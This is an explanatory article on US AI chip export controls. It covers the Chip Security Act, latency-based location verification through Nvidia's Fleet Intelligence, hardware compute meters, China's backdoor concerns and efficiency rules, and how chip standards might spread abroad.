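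The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to be included in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. He also approved the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

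Newer chips can already prove their identity through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the chip is genuine. The chip can also sign a report on its configuration, but neither the signature nor the report proves where the chip is.

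The server can estimate the chip's location by timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. A smuggler could make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem nearer. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

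Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses server data and such delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use the tool. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server sends its data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool works with the Hopper generation and later, but includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

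An industry group that includes Nvidia earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The new requirement weakens that objection, but Nvidia has not yet shown that the tool would stop a determined smuggler. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 2 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed penalties for customers that refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

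Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the data centres just across the border in Malaysia.

A location check also can't show who is using a chip. An operator in Malaysia could pass every check while renting all its computing power to ByteDance. To enforce the remote-access rule, BIS would need to know how much computing power each customer receives. Cloud companies already keep such records for billing, but BIS would have to trust those records or find a way to verify them.

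*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible hardware controls by how close they are to being usable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations and power use, but they are designed for finding faults, and software can access them. A more secure design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of authorised computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use no more than about 0.5 per cent of the H100's total of 80 billion, and space is therefore not the main obstacle.

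The bigger obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, secure meters would not become common until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be much closer to making enough chips of its own.

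### Why foreign buyers may distrust a tracked chip

An American security standard can give another government a reason to reject a product, as the case of Nvidia's H20 chip shows. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Senators had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

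A location check reports where a chip is but, unlike a kill switch, doesn't shut it down. That may not reassure buyers who can't confirm that a chip has no kill switch. Fleet Intelligence customers can read the code of the program that runs on their own servers, but they can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service or every circuit in the chip.

Ansari suggests features that reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, like the seals international nuclear inspectors use. A buyer might accept such a feature more readily if its own experts could examine it too. That would make a country that wants Nvidia's chips less distrustful, but probably not Beijing if its main aim is to protect Huawei.

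Outside China, Nvidia is unlikely to lose many sales to distrust soon, because buyers have few alternatives. According to Tom's Hardware, strong demand in China forced Huawei to shelve its plans to sell Ascend chips worldwide. Distrust will matter more if Huawei or a European company can later offer a comparable chip without American tracking.

### How an efficiency rule could exclude the H20

China has also used a performance threshold that could keep out an American chip without naming it. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the state planning agency had advised companies to use chips that met strict energy-efficiency requirements when they built or expanded data centres. Nvidia's H20 did not meet them. Officials had not enforced the rules strictly, and companies were still buying the chip.

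The table divides each chip's speed at 16-bit arithmetic by its maximum power, using the makers' published figures. The H20 did badly on this measure because Nvidia had reduced its computing speed to comply with American export controls but left it with fast memory, which still uses a lot of power.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Power in watts | Trillion operations per second per watt |
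|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 400 | 0.37 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 256 | 310 | 0.83 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |

If the minimum were 0.5, for example, Huawei's chip from 2019 would pass and the H20 would fail. To pass, Nvidia would have had to cut the H20's power to 296 watts, perhaps by slowing the memory, which was the chip's main attraction. Nvidia could not have solved the problem by making the chip faster, because it already scored 2,368 on BIS's measure of total processing performance, just below the limit of 2,400 that applied to it.

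The choice of measure also affects which chip looks efficient. When a model generates text, memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 can move about 10 gigabytes per second for each watt, compared with about 7 for the H200. A rule based on memory speed per watt would therefore have ranked the H20 above the H200.

An efficiency rule has the advantage of looking neutral, since in principle it applies to every supplier and reduces electricity use. But it excludes only chips that perform badly on the chosen measure. The H200 would easily pass a rule that the H20 failed, and Beijing instead restricted the H200 through customs controls and import limits.

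### Whose standards can spread abroad

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) why companies often follow European Union rules even outside Europe. A large market can set rules for others, she argues, if it meets five conditions:

1. The market is too valuable for companies to abandon.
2. Its government has the expertise and power to enforce rules.
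3. It chooses to set strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers.
5. Companies find it cheaper or easier to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for that market.

The United States is a far larger market for AI accelerators than China or the EU. China is a much larger buyer of chipmaking equipment, so it has a better chance of setting standards for those machines. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, add that ASML gives Europe great leverage in chip supply chains, but this is a seller's power and does not meet the first condition, market size.

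All three governments can enforce rules, but the EU is the most divided. Bradford and colleagues expect the United States to keep favouring export controls led by the executive branch, and the EU to rely largely on national measures while it tries to develop a common strategy. China's government can use its control over companies to act through unpublished instructions as well as formal standards. Those instructions can quickly change what companies in China buy, but foreign companies can hardly adopt them as standards without seeing them.

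The United States and China have been more willing than the EU to set strict rules for AI chips. Europe's strictest AI rules concern models. As Ansari notes, the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whichever chips they use. The EU also requires large data centres to report their energy use but has not set a minimum efficiency for accelerators.

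A company could easily avoid such a minimum by training its model in Texas and then selling it to Europeans. The AI Act avoids this problem by applying to models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. China's chip standards had the same weakness while Chinese developers could rent computing power in Malaysia. The American remote-access rule has made that harder, so more Chinese developers will have to use chips that Beijing approves. American export controls are the hardest to avoid by moving, because they still apply to chips after they leave the country.

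The fifth condition depends on the kind of standard. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so a Chinese efficiency rule might change only that version. A security feature in the circuits is harder to confine to one market because designing a separate chip is expensive. Software is easier to vary by market, and Nvidia is requiring only neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

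The United States therefore comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but the Chip Security Act would use the country's power over exports rather than its purchasing power. If Microsoft and Amazon also asked for location checks in their American data centres, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to make the checks standard worldwide. Buyers in Thailand or Brazil might then trust them more readily, because Nvidia's largest American customers would have accepted them too.
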